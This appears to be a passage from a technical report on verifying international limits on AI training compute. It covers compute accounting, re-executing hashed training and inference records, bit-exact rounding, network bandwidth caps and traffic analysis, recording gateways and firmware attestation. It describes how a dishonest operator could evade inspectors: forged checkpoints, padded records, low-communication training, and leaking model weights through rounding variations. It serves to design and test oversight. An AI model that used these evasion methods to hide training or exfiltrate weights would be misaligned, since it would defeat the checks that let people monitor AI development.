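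Records of chip failures can also help an inspector distinguish training from inference. In most large training runs, one broken chip halts all the others, because every step needs a gradient from each group of chips. When a chip fails at an inference site, other servers take over its work.

An operator hiding a run can delete or rewrite all of the site's records, but it has to keep them consistent with each other. A checkpoint saved at 3 a.m. leaves an entry in both the job's log and the storage log, and the chips' power draw may dip while they wait for the save to finish. Missing entries prove little, since sites also lose logs for innocent reasons, but they give an inspector a place to start looking.

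### Adding up the computing

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting as a registry of everything a site's chips did. The inspector verifies the entries, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. At the example site, the account for one quarter would go like this:

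1. Count the chip-hours. With 4,096 chips and 90 days, there are 8.85 million.
2. Estimate the capacity. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours could produce 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. Add up the verified work. Suppose the operator proves that it ran 25 trillion tokens through a model with 200 billion parameters. That takes 10^25 FLOP.
4. Subtract. The remainder is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 27% of the limit.

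The remainder is the most training that the account leaves room for. Some or all of it may be idle time.

The weak number here is utilisation. The inspector can count chips and hours accurately, but has to estimate how efficiently the chips worked.

| Assumed utilisation | Capacity in 90 days (FLOP) | Verified inference (FLOP) | Unexplained remainder (FLOP) | Time for the remainder to reach 10^25 |
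|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.96 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^25 | −0.04 × 10^25 | Never |
| 40% | 1.27 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^25 | 0.27 × 10^25 | 328 days |
| 50% | 1.59 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^25 | 0.59 × 10^25 | 152 days |

A ten-point error in assumed utilization shifts the remainder by 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP a quarter, however much work the operator declared. An inspector who assumes 40% when the operator achieves 50% would overlook enough computing to reach the limit in about nine months, or in 28 days under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The negative remainder at 30% means that either the inspector's estimate is too low or the operator has claimed work it didn't do.

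Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They want inspectors to lean towards a high estimate, so that an operator can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than expected. However, honest operators may then be unable to explain capacity they never used. As one remedy, they suggest that inspectors help the operator's engineers reach the assumed efficiency.

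Inference makes this problem worse because generating answers leaves the arithmetic units partly idle. Suppose an honest operator used every chip to serve customers all quarter and achieved only 10% utilization. The chips would have performed 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who assumed 40% would report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP as unexplained, almost the whole limit, even though the chips had no spare time.

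Keeping the account in chip-hours would be safer. The inspector could run a sample of the declared service on a reference server, measure how long it takes, and scale the result up to the full service. That replaces a guess about efficiency with a measurement, but the measurement depends on the operator describing its set-up truthfully. Serving customers in small batches takes more chip-hours than serving them in large ones, so an operator that claimed small batches but used large ones would have spare hours that don't appear in the account.

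The treaty also has to define which operations count. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, so the chip performs more operations than the formula 6 × N × D predicts. Ordinary inference doesn't repeat calculations this way, so its count is the same whether or not repeated operations are included.

### Re-running part of a training run

Accounting is reliable only if the work it counts has been verified. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for verifying training under an international agreement. The operator would keep a transcript of each run, made up of its settings, its training data in order, and a series of checkpoints. The operator would give the inspector a hash of the transcript, which is a short code calculated from the transcript that would change completely if anyone altered it.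 The hash reveals nothing useful about the transcript's contents, but it commits the operator to them.

The inspector then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints to test on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster loads the first checkpoint in each pair, trains it on the declared data, and compares the result with the second. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector checks only a sample of pairs.

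In Shavit's plan, the chips would also save snapshots of their memory at random times, and the operator would have to produce a transcript that explains each snapshot an inspector found. He estimated that a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

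Shavit foresaw that an operator might stay below the limit by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the model that the last one produced. He proposed requiring each run to start from random parameters generated by a known program from a short seed, so that inspectors could reproduce the starting point. This would rule out fine-tuning as a separate run, so a treaty that allows fine-tuning would have to add the compute used in earlier runs to the total.

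In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed practical tests for detecting false training transcripts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model was unusually good at predicting the text it had just trained on, and this advantage faded at later checkpoints. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. Looking for it in 1% of the data, together with checking the data order, takes about 1.3% of the original run's computing, which is little enough to test every segment.

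The researchers then falsified their own records. When they joined two different runs, the parameters changed abruptly at the join. They smoothed the change by inserting averages of the two models. This made the loss curve look normal, but the inserted checkpoints failed the memory test. Undeclared training text was harder to find, because an inspector can't test a model's memory of text that nobody has disclosed. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more text in the form of computer code, changed the parameters by a suspiciously large amount. Re-running that segment confirmed the discrepancy.

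These tests would miss modest additions to a few segments. That is a serious gap for someone looking for copyrighted text or a planted backdoor. It matters less for enforcing a limit on computing, because an operator hiding a much larger run inside a small declared one has to hide a lot of training. A greater concern is that the evidence for these tests comes from language models with at most a billion parameters.

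### Re-running inference, and how much of it

Baker and colleagues extend the method to inference and other work. At the example site, the operator would store the prompts, answers, model version and settings for each batch of requests, and send the inspector a hash of each record before learning which ones the inspector would choose. The inspector would pick records at random, and the operator would load them into the trusted cluster. The cluster would check each record against its hash, run the prompts again and report whether the answers matched. For a physics simulation, it would re-run the stretch between two saved states.

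A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared result. The inspector also has to rule out an invented record that leads to the same result. Baker and colleagues list further conditions that would make such a record harder to construct. For training, these include a verifiably random starting point and data order, and improvement at about the rate researchers expect for that amount of computing. For inference, the inspector could require the intermediate results to match as well as the answers. It is unclear which combination of conditions would be enough.

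Re-execution prevents the operator from filling a gap in the accounts with work that never took place, though it doesn't find hidden work directly. Baker and colleagues warn of three kinds of padding: reporting the same work more than once, declaring code with pointless calculations that the chips never performed, and claiming to have run a large model when a method that needs less computation could predict its answers. Inspectors can search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results. Pointless calculations are probably the hardest to find, because a person or an automated tool has to understand the code.

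The number of records to re-run follows from a short calculation. If a fraction f of the records is false, one record chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. The probability that k independent choices are all genuine is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a site with billions of records needs no larger sample than one with millions. The table shows the formula's results for the example site, assuming the operator invents customer requests to account for every chip that is secretly training.

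| Covert run | Chips training, of 4,096 | False share of records | Records to re-run for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,215 | 78.5% | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 793 | 19.4% | 14 |
| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 7.8% | 37 |
| 10^23 FLOP in about three months | 32 | 0.8% | 382 |

These small samples are enough only if every false record fails when the cluster re-runs it and the inspector chooses records in proportion to the computing they claim. If half of the false records pass, the inspector needs a sample about twice as large for the smaller runs. If every record has an equal chance of selection, an operator could put its false claims into a few very large records that the inspector would seldom pick.

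Random sampling is likely to miss a falsehood confined to one place. If one segment of a training transcript out of 1,000 is false, re-running 50 at random gives only a 5% chance of finding it. The tests that Choi and colleagues developed help here because they take little compute, so the inspector can apply them to all 1,000 segments and re-run the ones that look odd.

### Why two machines give different answers

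Re-execution is complicated because the same calculation often gives different numbers. Computers store only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among many small units, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

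The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in software that converts text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the results by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.0001 with 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. Repeating a run under the same conditions gave identical results. Results from one 8-bit method varied much more, by up to 0.03, depending on which other texts were in the batch.

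An inspector could accept any answer that is close enough, but that would give the operator some leeway to cheat. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which aims to remove this leeway, notes that approximate matching could hide modified software, unreported requests in a batch, or secret information encoded in small variations of the output. The paper won the best paper award, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers.

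Cankaya ran widely used inference software on several types of Nvidia GPU without any special settings. As long as he kept the conditions fixed, the results were identical to the last binary digit, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exception was some models with compressed parameters, whose software added partial sums in whatever order they happened to arrive. To reproduce a result exactly, an inspector needs to know:

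- the type of chip
- the exact parameters of the model
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the last of these normally changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

He also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the inspector doesn't need the operator's hardware. For one of the two main building blocks of a small language model, Qwen 3 4B, the program predicted every intermediate value exactly on four chip types (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the other, more complicated block, it made no errors in 71 million values.

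This makes rounding useful as evidence. If an operator claimed to run small, slow batches but ran large, fast ones, the last digits of its results would usually not match its claim, revealing spare computing time that it hadn't accounted for. However, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the prefill stage for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The software for DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, is designed so that batch size doesn't affect rounding. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require operators to use software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

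The checks take little compute. In his example, re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. If one record in a thousand were false, this would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. One eight-chip server at 40% utilisation could do the work in 20 minutes. About three ordinary high-end processors could do it in a day, though at least 30 would be needed if they also had to imitate the chip's rounding.

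Cankaya tested only inference, and there is no equivalent result for training. Some common software for the backward pass adds numbers in the order they arrive, so its results can vary between runs. Repeatable versions exist, and he reports that developers of leading models already prefer them, but until someone tests whether a training run can be reproduced exactly, inspectors will have to allow some tolerance. His program also doesn't yet cover chips from other manufacturers or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which include most of the leading models.

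Another option is to compute with whole numbers, which can be added without rounding. Baker and colleagues consider converting models to whole-number arithmetic the simplest solution for inference. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on a GPU and an ordinary processor with this approach. Its speed tests compare versions of its own software, so they don't show how much speed a commercial service would lose by switching.

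### Work that is hard to verify

A dishonest operator could write a training program that only appears to train. Baker and colleagues give the example of code that overwrites the parameters with values prepared in advance and stored in the "training data". Re-running this code would reproduce the declared checkpoints exactly. They suggest making operators divide their code into standard parts for the forward pass, the gradient and the update. Inspectors could then connect the parts themselves and replace the gradient calculation with a version known to be correct. They could also trace samples of the data to their origin. These measures restrict what a forger can do, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient.

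Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the operator may not have to forge much. If it declares the generation of answers as ordinary inference, the records will pass re-execution, since the chips did generate those answers. With software like the Cantonese project's, the operator could truthfully account for about 80% of the chip time and need to hide only the rest. The inspector would have to find out who received the answers, using customers' records or devices that record network traffic. The tests from Choi and colleagues don't apply here either, because they require the training data to exist before the run starts.

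AI chips are also used for work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to other processors, re-running it from saved states, or inspecting the code where it isn't sensitive. Shavit accepted that some chips might have to be exempt until someone finds a reliable way to tell AI work from other work.

Research also produces jobs that are neither proper training runs nor services for customers. Engineers test fragments of code, time individual operations, merge models, and start jobs that crash within minutes. Many of these jobs leave no checkpoint to re-run and no answers to compare. An inspector could give the operator a fixed allowance for such work, but even a small allowance would permit a lot of computation over a year. At the example site, 2% of the chips running at 40% utilisation would perform 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is a tenth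 of the example limit, but more than the MIRI draft would permit for a whole training run.

### The operator's secrets

An inspector needs records that are among an AI company's most valuable assets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues' method requires the operator to disclose its training data, parameters and code. Inference records also contain customers' private messages, which some AI companies offer not to keep.

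Hashes and a trusted cluster would let the operator prove its claims without showing the inspector the material. The operator can check that nothing leaves the cluster except an agreed result, such as a pass or a fail. But both sides have to trust the machines, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". To re-run training, the cluster also needs hardware that can closely reproduce the operator's results, so someone has to update it as the operator buys new chips.

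Customer data needs separate protection because the operator has to store it before anyone inspects it. Baker and colleagues propose keeping it for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or having the inspector select hashes early so that the operator can delete everything else. They estimate that storage adds about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model, so cost isn't much of an obstacle. Training checkpoints are bulkier, and the operator would have to keep a series of them for every run until the inspector had finished.

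A failed match isn't always a violation, because memory errors can change a result. These errors are rare enough that repeating the calculation should settle most cases. If the discrepancy remains, Baker and colleagues would have the inspector first ask for an explanation, then re-run more of the suspicious work. The inspector could then ask for more detailed test results and eventually for permission to read the code, which would require the operator to reveal some of its secrets to show that it had complied.

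## Reading the network that joins the chips

An inspector can tell ordinary training from inference quite easily by measuring the traffic between groups of chips, because only training has to average gradients at every step. At the example site, training would move about 10,000 times as much data between groups as inference does. Published training methods that exchange updates less often cut that ratio to about 20. Training that fits inside one group doesn't show up in this traffic.

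### The layers of the network

A data centre has several networks, and each carries different evidence.

| Layer | What it joins | What travels on it | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside a server or rack | 8 to 72 chips, often by copper cable | Partial results of single calculations | Little, because copper is hard to tap |
| Compute fabric | Servers and racks, mostly by optical fibre | Gradients in training, partial results in inference | Which chips share a job and how often they exchange data |
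| Storage network | Servers and disks | Training text, model files, checkpoints | Which data a job read and when it saved a checkpoint |
| Management network | Servers and the operator's control machines | Job schedules, programs, commands | What the operator told the chips to do |
| Outside connections | The site and the rest of the world | Customers' prompts, answers, downloads | What went in and what came out |

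Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that real sites have no standard layout, and that some operators run two or more of these networks through the same switches. An inspector has to start by tracing every route data could take, since a meter on the compute fabric would miss gradients sent over the storage network.

Copper cables cover distances of up to three to five metres, and optical fibre covers longer ones. An inspector can copy the signal in a fibre with a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light and has no software to tamper with. Copper has no passive equivalent, so a copper tap has to read the signal and resend it. Cankaya expects that this would need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation before production.

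This blind spot is growing because manufacturers are connecting more chips with copper. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 chips, and racks with 576 are coming. Google's pods, or groups of chips, can exceed 9,000. The whole example site would fit inside one pod, so a meter placed only between pods would record nothing from a forbidden run there.

### What the equipment shows

Switches, which forward data from one cable to another, are the most useful equipment to examine. They can record the sender, receiver, size, start time and duration of each transfer without copying its contents. The network cards in each server separately count the bytes sent and received. If the cards' totals are higher than the switches', some data took a route the inspector doesn't know about.

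Optical modules are small plug-in devices that convert between electrical signals and light at each end of a fibre. Their number and rated speed show how much data the network could carry. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026), a manufacturer's account of its own market, describes a move from 400 to 800 gigabits per second, with 1,600 to follow. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes a second, since a byte is eight bits.

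A topology file is the operator's map of which port connects to which. An inspector can check it by tracing a sample of cables, then compare it with the scheduler log. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) describes a training cluster where large jobs took chips in multiples of eight and the scheduler tried to place each job's chips close together on the network. A single job occupying many neighbouring servers would fit that pattern.

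The cabling is also evidence of what the network was designed for. A network for large training runs usually gives every chip its own fast network card and has enough cables for all the chips to send at full speed at once. Each first-level switch then has as many cables going up to the rest of the network as down to the servers, for example 32 of each. An operator that runs only inference could save money by installing only four cables going up. But an honest operator may well buy the higher-capacity network in case its needs change, and suppliers sell the same standard units, such as one with 32 servers and 256 chips, for both training and inference.

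### Why inference also needs fast links

A large model has to be divided among chips even to answer a question, so fast links by themselves don't indicate training. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 290 billion parameters takes up 580 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than seven H100s, and storing conversations takes additional memory.

Chips that share a model must combine their partial results many times for each token, so slow links would delay the answer. Inference also has two phases, and data must pass between them. One group of chips processes the prompt and sends its intermediate results to another group, which generates the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described serving its V3 and R1 models this way, with four servers in each prompt-processing group and 18 in each generating group. At eight chips per server, the larger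 group has 144 chips.

An inspector should therefore expect heavy traffic inside groups of up to a few hundred chips and focus on how much passes between groups that hold separate copies of a model.

### How copies combine their gradients

*RAPID-LLM* (2025), a tool for predicting how clusters perform, covers six ways of dividing a model's work among chips, and large runs use several at once. Tensor parallelism splits each layer among chips, which produces so much traffic that engineers usually keep it inside one server. Pipeline parallelism gives each server a few consecutive layers, and each server passes its results to the next. Data parallelism copies this whole arrangement and gives each copy a different share of the batch.

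In one common method for averaging the gradients, the groups that hold the copies form a ring and divide the gradient into as many pieces as there are groups. Each group passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After one trip round the ring the sums are complete, and a second trip delivers them to every group. Each group therefore sends nearly twice as much data as the gradient contains. The figures below count the gradient only once, so they understate the traffic.

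For the model with 290 billion parameters, the gradient is 0.58 terabytes at two bytes per correction. Suppose the operator of the example site trains 25 copies on 128 chips each, with 16 million tokens in a batch:

1. One step takes 6 × (2.9 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^7), or 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP.
2. The 3,200 chips together perform 1.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, so a step takes about 21.8 seconds.
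3. Each group sends 0.58 terabytes in that time, an average of 27 gigabytes a second.

The same 128 chips need far less bandwidth when they run inference. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use 10,000 tokens a second as a rough upper figure for each chip and two bytes as a reasonable size for a token. At those values, the group needs 128 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 megabytes, a second. In their own calculation, for a model with 671 billion parameters and ten-second training steps, training needs closer to 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

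The averages also show why cabling is weak evidence. Suppose the operator left each group of 128 chips with a single 100-gigabit link to the others, which is very little for a modern cluster. One exchange would take 46 seconds, and training would still run at about a third of normal speed. A limit that rules out training has to be far lower than anything an engineer would choose for other reasons.

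### Testing a bandwidth limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set out to test such a limit in a project supervised by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft. They rented two servers with two A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit link, and installed a program that reported how much data passed between the servers.

The researchers trained two language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3.7 billion. Both runs averaged 2–3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text generation used about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and video needed less because the chips spent longer computing each clip, so neither used enough bandwidth to look like training.

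Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would let these services operate but stop either training run from finishing in a reasonable time. At that rate, one exchange for the 290-billion-parameter model would take 6.7 days.

A working site would need a different limit. The image service received only one request every two seconds, so a moderately busy image service would exceed 1 megabyte a second. The 128-chip group in the calculation above would exceed that limit with text alone. An inspector would have to base the limit on the number of chips in the group and the service they provide, perhaps 5 megabytes a second for the 128-chip group.

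Loading a model is another problem, because a finished model with 290 billion parameters is the same size as its gradient and would also take 6.7 days to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. The researchers suggest allowing occasional bursts, or having the operator load each model from a server that the inspector trusts. Loading at least moves data in only one direction, whereas groups that average gradients both send and receive.

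The experiment falls far short of the conditions of a treaty inspection. The researchers call their monitor "trivially spoofable", because it runs on the operator's machines and the operator could change what it reports. It also sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts, so they recommend basing alarms on the total volume, such as 2 gigabytes in an hour. They used four chips and small models, and did not test the large multi-server groups that commercial services use. They report that Amodo, an engineering company, has separately built a prototype limiter on network cards with their own processors, which is a step towards measuring traffic without relying on the operator.

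The tests did not cover reinforcement learning either, which may be the larger gap because the chips that generate outputs never exchange gradients with one another. LoRA, which caused trouble for the power classifiers, also has only small gradients to exchange because it trains so few parameters.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Engineers have spent years reducing the traffic that training needs, mainly so they can use chips in different places. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group of chips starts with the same parameters and trains by itself for several hundred steps on its own share of the data. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The groups average these changes, apply the result to the shared starting parameters, and begin another round from there.

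With 500 local steps between exchanges, each group at the example site would send 0.58 terabytes every three hours instead of every 21.8 seconds. Each group would need enough memory for a full copy of the model and the data structures used to train it. For 290 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, that is 4.6 terabytes, and 128 H100s have 10.2 terabytes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on their two servers, also with 500 local steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The steady stream became occasional spikes of 150–200 megabytes a second, separated by long gaps. Those spikes were still thousands of times higher than the text service's traffic, and an alarm set at 1 megabyte a second caught them easily.

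Detecting the run is easier than preventing it, as the table shows for the 290-billion-parameter model. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the chips stop computing during each exchange and that the model learns the same amount per step with either method.

| Capacity between groups of 128 chips | Time for one exchange | Slowdown, exchange at every step | Slowdown, exchange every 500 steps |
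|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigabytes a second (one 400-gigabit link) | 12 seconds | 1.5 times | None |
| 12.5 gigabytes a second (one 100-gigabit link) | 46 seconds | 3 times | None |
| 125 megabytes a second | 77 minutes | 214 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 megabytes a second | 1.3 days | 5,300 times | 12 times |
| 1 megabyte a second | 6.7 days | 27,000 times | 54 times |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that patience wouldn't help an operator much, because a reasonable limit would slow training by a factor of about 100. That holds for ordinary training at every limit in the last three rows, but not for low-communication training. At 5 megabytes a second, roughly what the group needs for honest work, a 90-day run would take just under three years. That delay is still a strong deterrent, but newer versions of the method send less data, and a patient operator might accept the wait.

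The margin for detection also depends on the packaging around each token. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count two bytes per token, but a chatbot often sends each token to the customer inside a standard message of about 250 bytes. Cankaya estimates that packaged answers from 256 chips come to 96 megabytes a second, or 48 for a group of 128. The low-communication training run would average 53 megabytes a second. If the packaging happens inside the group, a meter that only counts bytes would record about as much traffic from inference as from training. So either the operator should add the packaging outside the metered boundary, or the inspector needs to know where the data went as well as how much there was.

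### A stronger claim for a looser limit

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit of 125 megabytes a second for each rack of 72 chips, which the company says is at least twice what legitimate inference needs. To make up for the looser limit, a router would send each request to a rack chosen at random, and racks could not contact one another directly. A rack holding one part of a model would then have great trouble getting its results to the rack holding the next part.

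The company developing the system claims that this would make covert training at least 350 times less efficient. That figure is for a model with 60 trillion parameters, which is ten times the size the racks are meant to serve and too large to train in a single rack. An AI model produced the estimates, and nobody has built the design or tested it against attacks. By the same estimates, covert training could be only about 25 times less efficient if the operator could choose which racks shared a router, so under the proposal, auditors would regularly reshuffle the racks.

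Lucid Computing says the figures don't cover models that fit within one rack. The 290-billion-parameter model in the example would fit easily, since it takes up 4.6 terabytes and the rack holds 13.5. The random router wouldn't break up its layers, and judging by the table above, a limit of 125 megabytes a second would barely slow a low-communication run. This design may suit a treaty that tries to prevent models much larger than today's, but it is a poor match for a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

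The operator would also have to run a model's web searches, and any programs the model calls, outside the rack. It could no longer keep a conversation on the chips that started it, so each new message would have to include the whole conversation so far.

### Reading traffic records

Records of which chips sent data to which others can reveal a job's structure even if the total volume is unremarkable. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a way to infer that structure on a commercial training platform. The platform's engineers couldn't see what customers were running on their rented chips, and wanted to find out why some jobs were slow.

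Chips in different jobs don't exchange data, so the software looks at one minute of traffic and puts any two chips that communicated into the same cluster. Switches can't record traffic that stays inside a server, so one job may appear as several clusters. The software uses the site's topology map to merge clusters that occupy exactly the same set of servers. It found 19 separate training jobs on 2,880 chips, and the customers' engineers confirmed them.

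The software then works out how each job divides its model. Transfers between stages of a pipeline all have the same size, while gradient exchanges are much larger and arrive in pieces of different sizes. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, the software classified every connection correctly from one minute of records. Because each training step ends with a gradient exchange, it could also estimate when each step began and ended, with an error of less than 0.3%.

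An inspector could use the same records to estimate the size of a run, which a power meter can't do reliably. The clusters show how many chips were used, and the gradient exchanges show how many training steps there were and how long each took. Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the total time and an assumed utilisation gives the total compute in FLOP. The amount of data in each exchange also roughly indicates how many parameters the model has.

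If the example site were really running inference in groups of 144 chips, its network traffic would show about 28 separate clusters. A forbidden training run completed in 90 days would connect more than 3,000 chips into a single cluster. Low-communication training would also connect them, but only while they exchanged data, so the inspector would need hours of traffic records instead of a minute's worth.

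Some legitimate services would also appear as a single large cluster. If any group of chips that reads prompts can pass its results to any group that generates answers, the software will put them all in one cluster. The inspector would then have to rely on the timing and direction of the traffic. Those transfers follow customers' requests and go one way, whereas gradient exchanges go both ways and repeat at regular intervals. Nobody has tested how well software can separate the two. Jiang and colleagues worked on a platform used only for training, where no customer had a reason to disguise a job.

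The records also expose private information, even though they contain no text or parameters. Customers of that platform had withheld the structure of their jobs from the provider, but the software recovered it within a minute. A rival state's inspectors would learn how an operator builds and runs its largest models.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

The outside connections carry much less data than the compute fabric, which makes it practical to record all of it. By Cankaya's estimate, the traffic from 256 chips serving customers would fit on a 1-gigabit link, so the example site would need about 12 gigabits a second. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would sit on these connections and handle data in four stages:

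1. The gateway replaces details that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, with random values, so that nobody can use them to carry a hidden message.
2. It holds the data for a few milliseconds and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing can't carry a message either.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents.
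4. The inspector later picks hashes for re-execution on a trusted cluster, as with the operator's own records.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. To generate the random values, each side's machine commits to a number and then reveals it, and the gateway combines the two numbers, so neither side can choose the result. A passive splitter on the inspector's line gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes.

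If each hash covers only a few tokens, the inspector can work out a message's contents by hashing all likely phrases and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could identify a phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

Storage is affordable. They calculate that, on deliberately wasteful assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, which would cost about €22.5 million in disks. For the example site, that scales down to 52 petabytes and a little under €1 million.

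The gateway is meant to stop the operator from taking the results of training out of the building. It doesn't detect training directly. An operator could still train a model and use it inside, and a short outgoing message might be enough to pass on the model's useful output. The design also does little to restrict incoming traffic.

Even outgoing traffic can leak data, because re-running tolerates small rounding differences. A dishonest operator could use them to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token of its answers. For 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the example site, sending out the 290-billion-parameter model this way would take about 66 days. There is good reason to insist on exact re-execution, because it would close most of this gap.

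All this assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Only physical inspection can establish that the building has no undeclared cables or radio transmitters. Nobody has built the device yet, although similar equipment already records trades at stock exchanges. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

### Choosing between the three

| | Bandwidth cap | Traffic records | Recording gateway |
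|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The amount of data crossing a group's boundary | The sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer | Everything that enters or leaves the site |
| Effect on a covert run | Slows it | Reveals it | Makes the trained model hard to remove |
| What the operator gives away | Almost nothing | The number, size and structure of its jobs | Hashes, and some data to a trusted cluster |
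| Main weakness | Low-communication training, if the cap is loose | Untested on inference or on disguised training | Does not prevent use of the model on site |
| Tests so far | Four chips | Thousands of chips with honest users | No working device |

A simple cap is the quickest to install. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the software would take a couple of person-weeks, though a version that an operator can't forge would need separate hardware. Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, and taps on the optical part of the compute fabric roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. The fabric carries too much data to record in full, so those taps would copy random samples.

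Interpreting the samples is harder than collecting them. According to Baker and colleagues, using the data passing between chips to show that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed is an open research problem. An inspector who has to start soon would do better with a cap on each group and records of the traffic between groups, both on hardware the operator doesn't control. The inspector could add the gateway once someone has built one.

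That combination would make a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days very hard to hide at the example site. It would not help enforce the 10^23 limit in the MIRI draft, because the four servers needed to reach it would fit inside one inference group, where fast links are legitimate and gradients would not have to cross the group's boundary.

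## Whether the firmware's own reports can be believed

Several checks in the earlier sections use numbers from the operator's own machines, such as the power a chip draws or the bytes a network card has sent. Those numbers pass through firmware, the low-level software stored in a device to start it and control its hardware. An operator who can change the firmware can therefore make it report false numbers.

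Chip makers' main defence is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it started with. This works well against an intruder who can reach only the software, but an inspector has a harder problem because the suspect owns the machines and can open them in private. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access to a server was enough to obtain keys that make such statements credible.

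### The firmware in one server

Each main part of a server has its own firmware.

| Part | What its firmware controls | What an inspector could read from it | What altered firmware could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Start-up, memory, clock speed, power limits | Power, temperature, memory use, operation counts | All of these readings |
| Main board | Start-up of the main processor and attached devices | Firmware hashes, security settings, list of parts | A setting, or the presence of a part |
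| Management controller | Remote restarts, firmware updates, fans | Event log, restart times, sensor readings | The log, and possibly the firmware of other parts |
| Network card | Data going to and from other servers | Byte counts, link speed, addresses | The amount and destination of traffic |
| Power supplies and rack power units | Conversion and distribution of electricity | Voltage, current, total energy | The power draw of a server or rack |

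The management controller, a small separate computer on the main board, deserves the closest attention. It keeps running when the server is off so that staff can restart or repair the machine remotely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's security features, lists it among the routes an attacker could use to reach a chip's settings. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a flaw in AMI's widely used management-controller firmware to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting.

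### How a reading reaches the inspector

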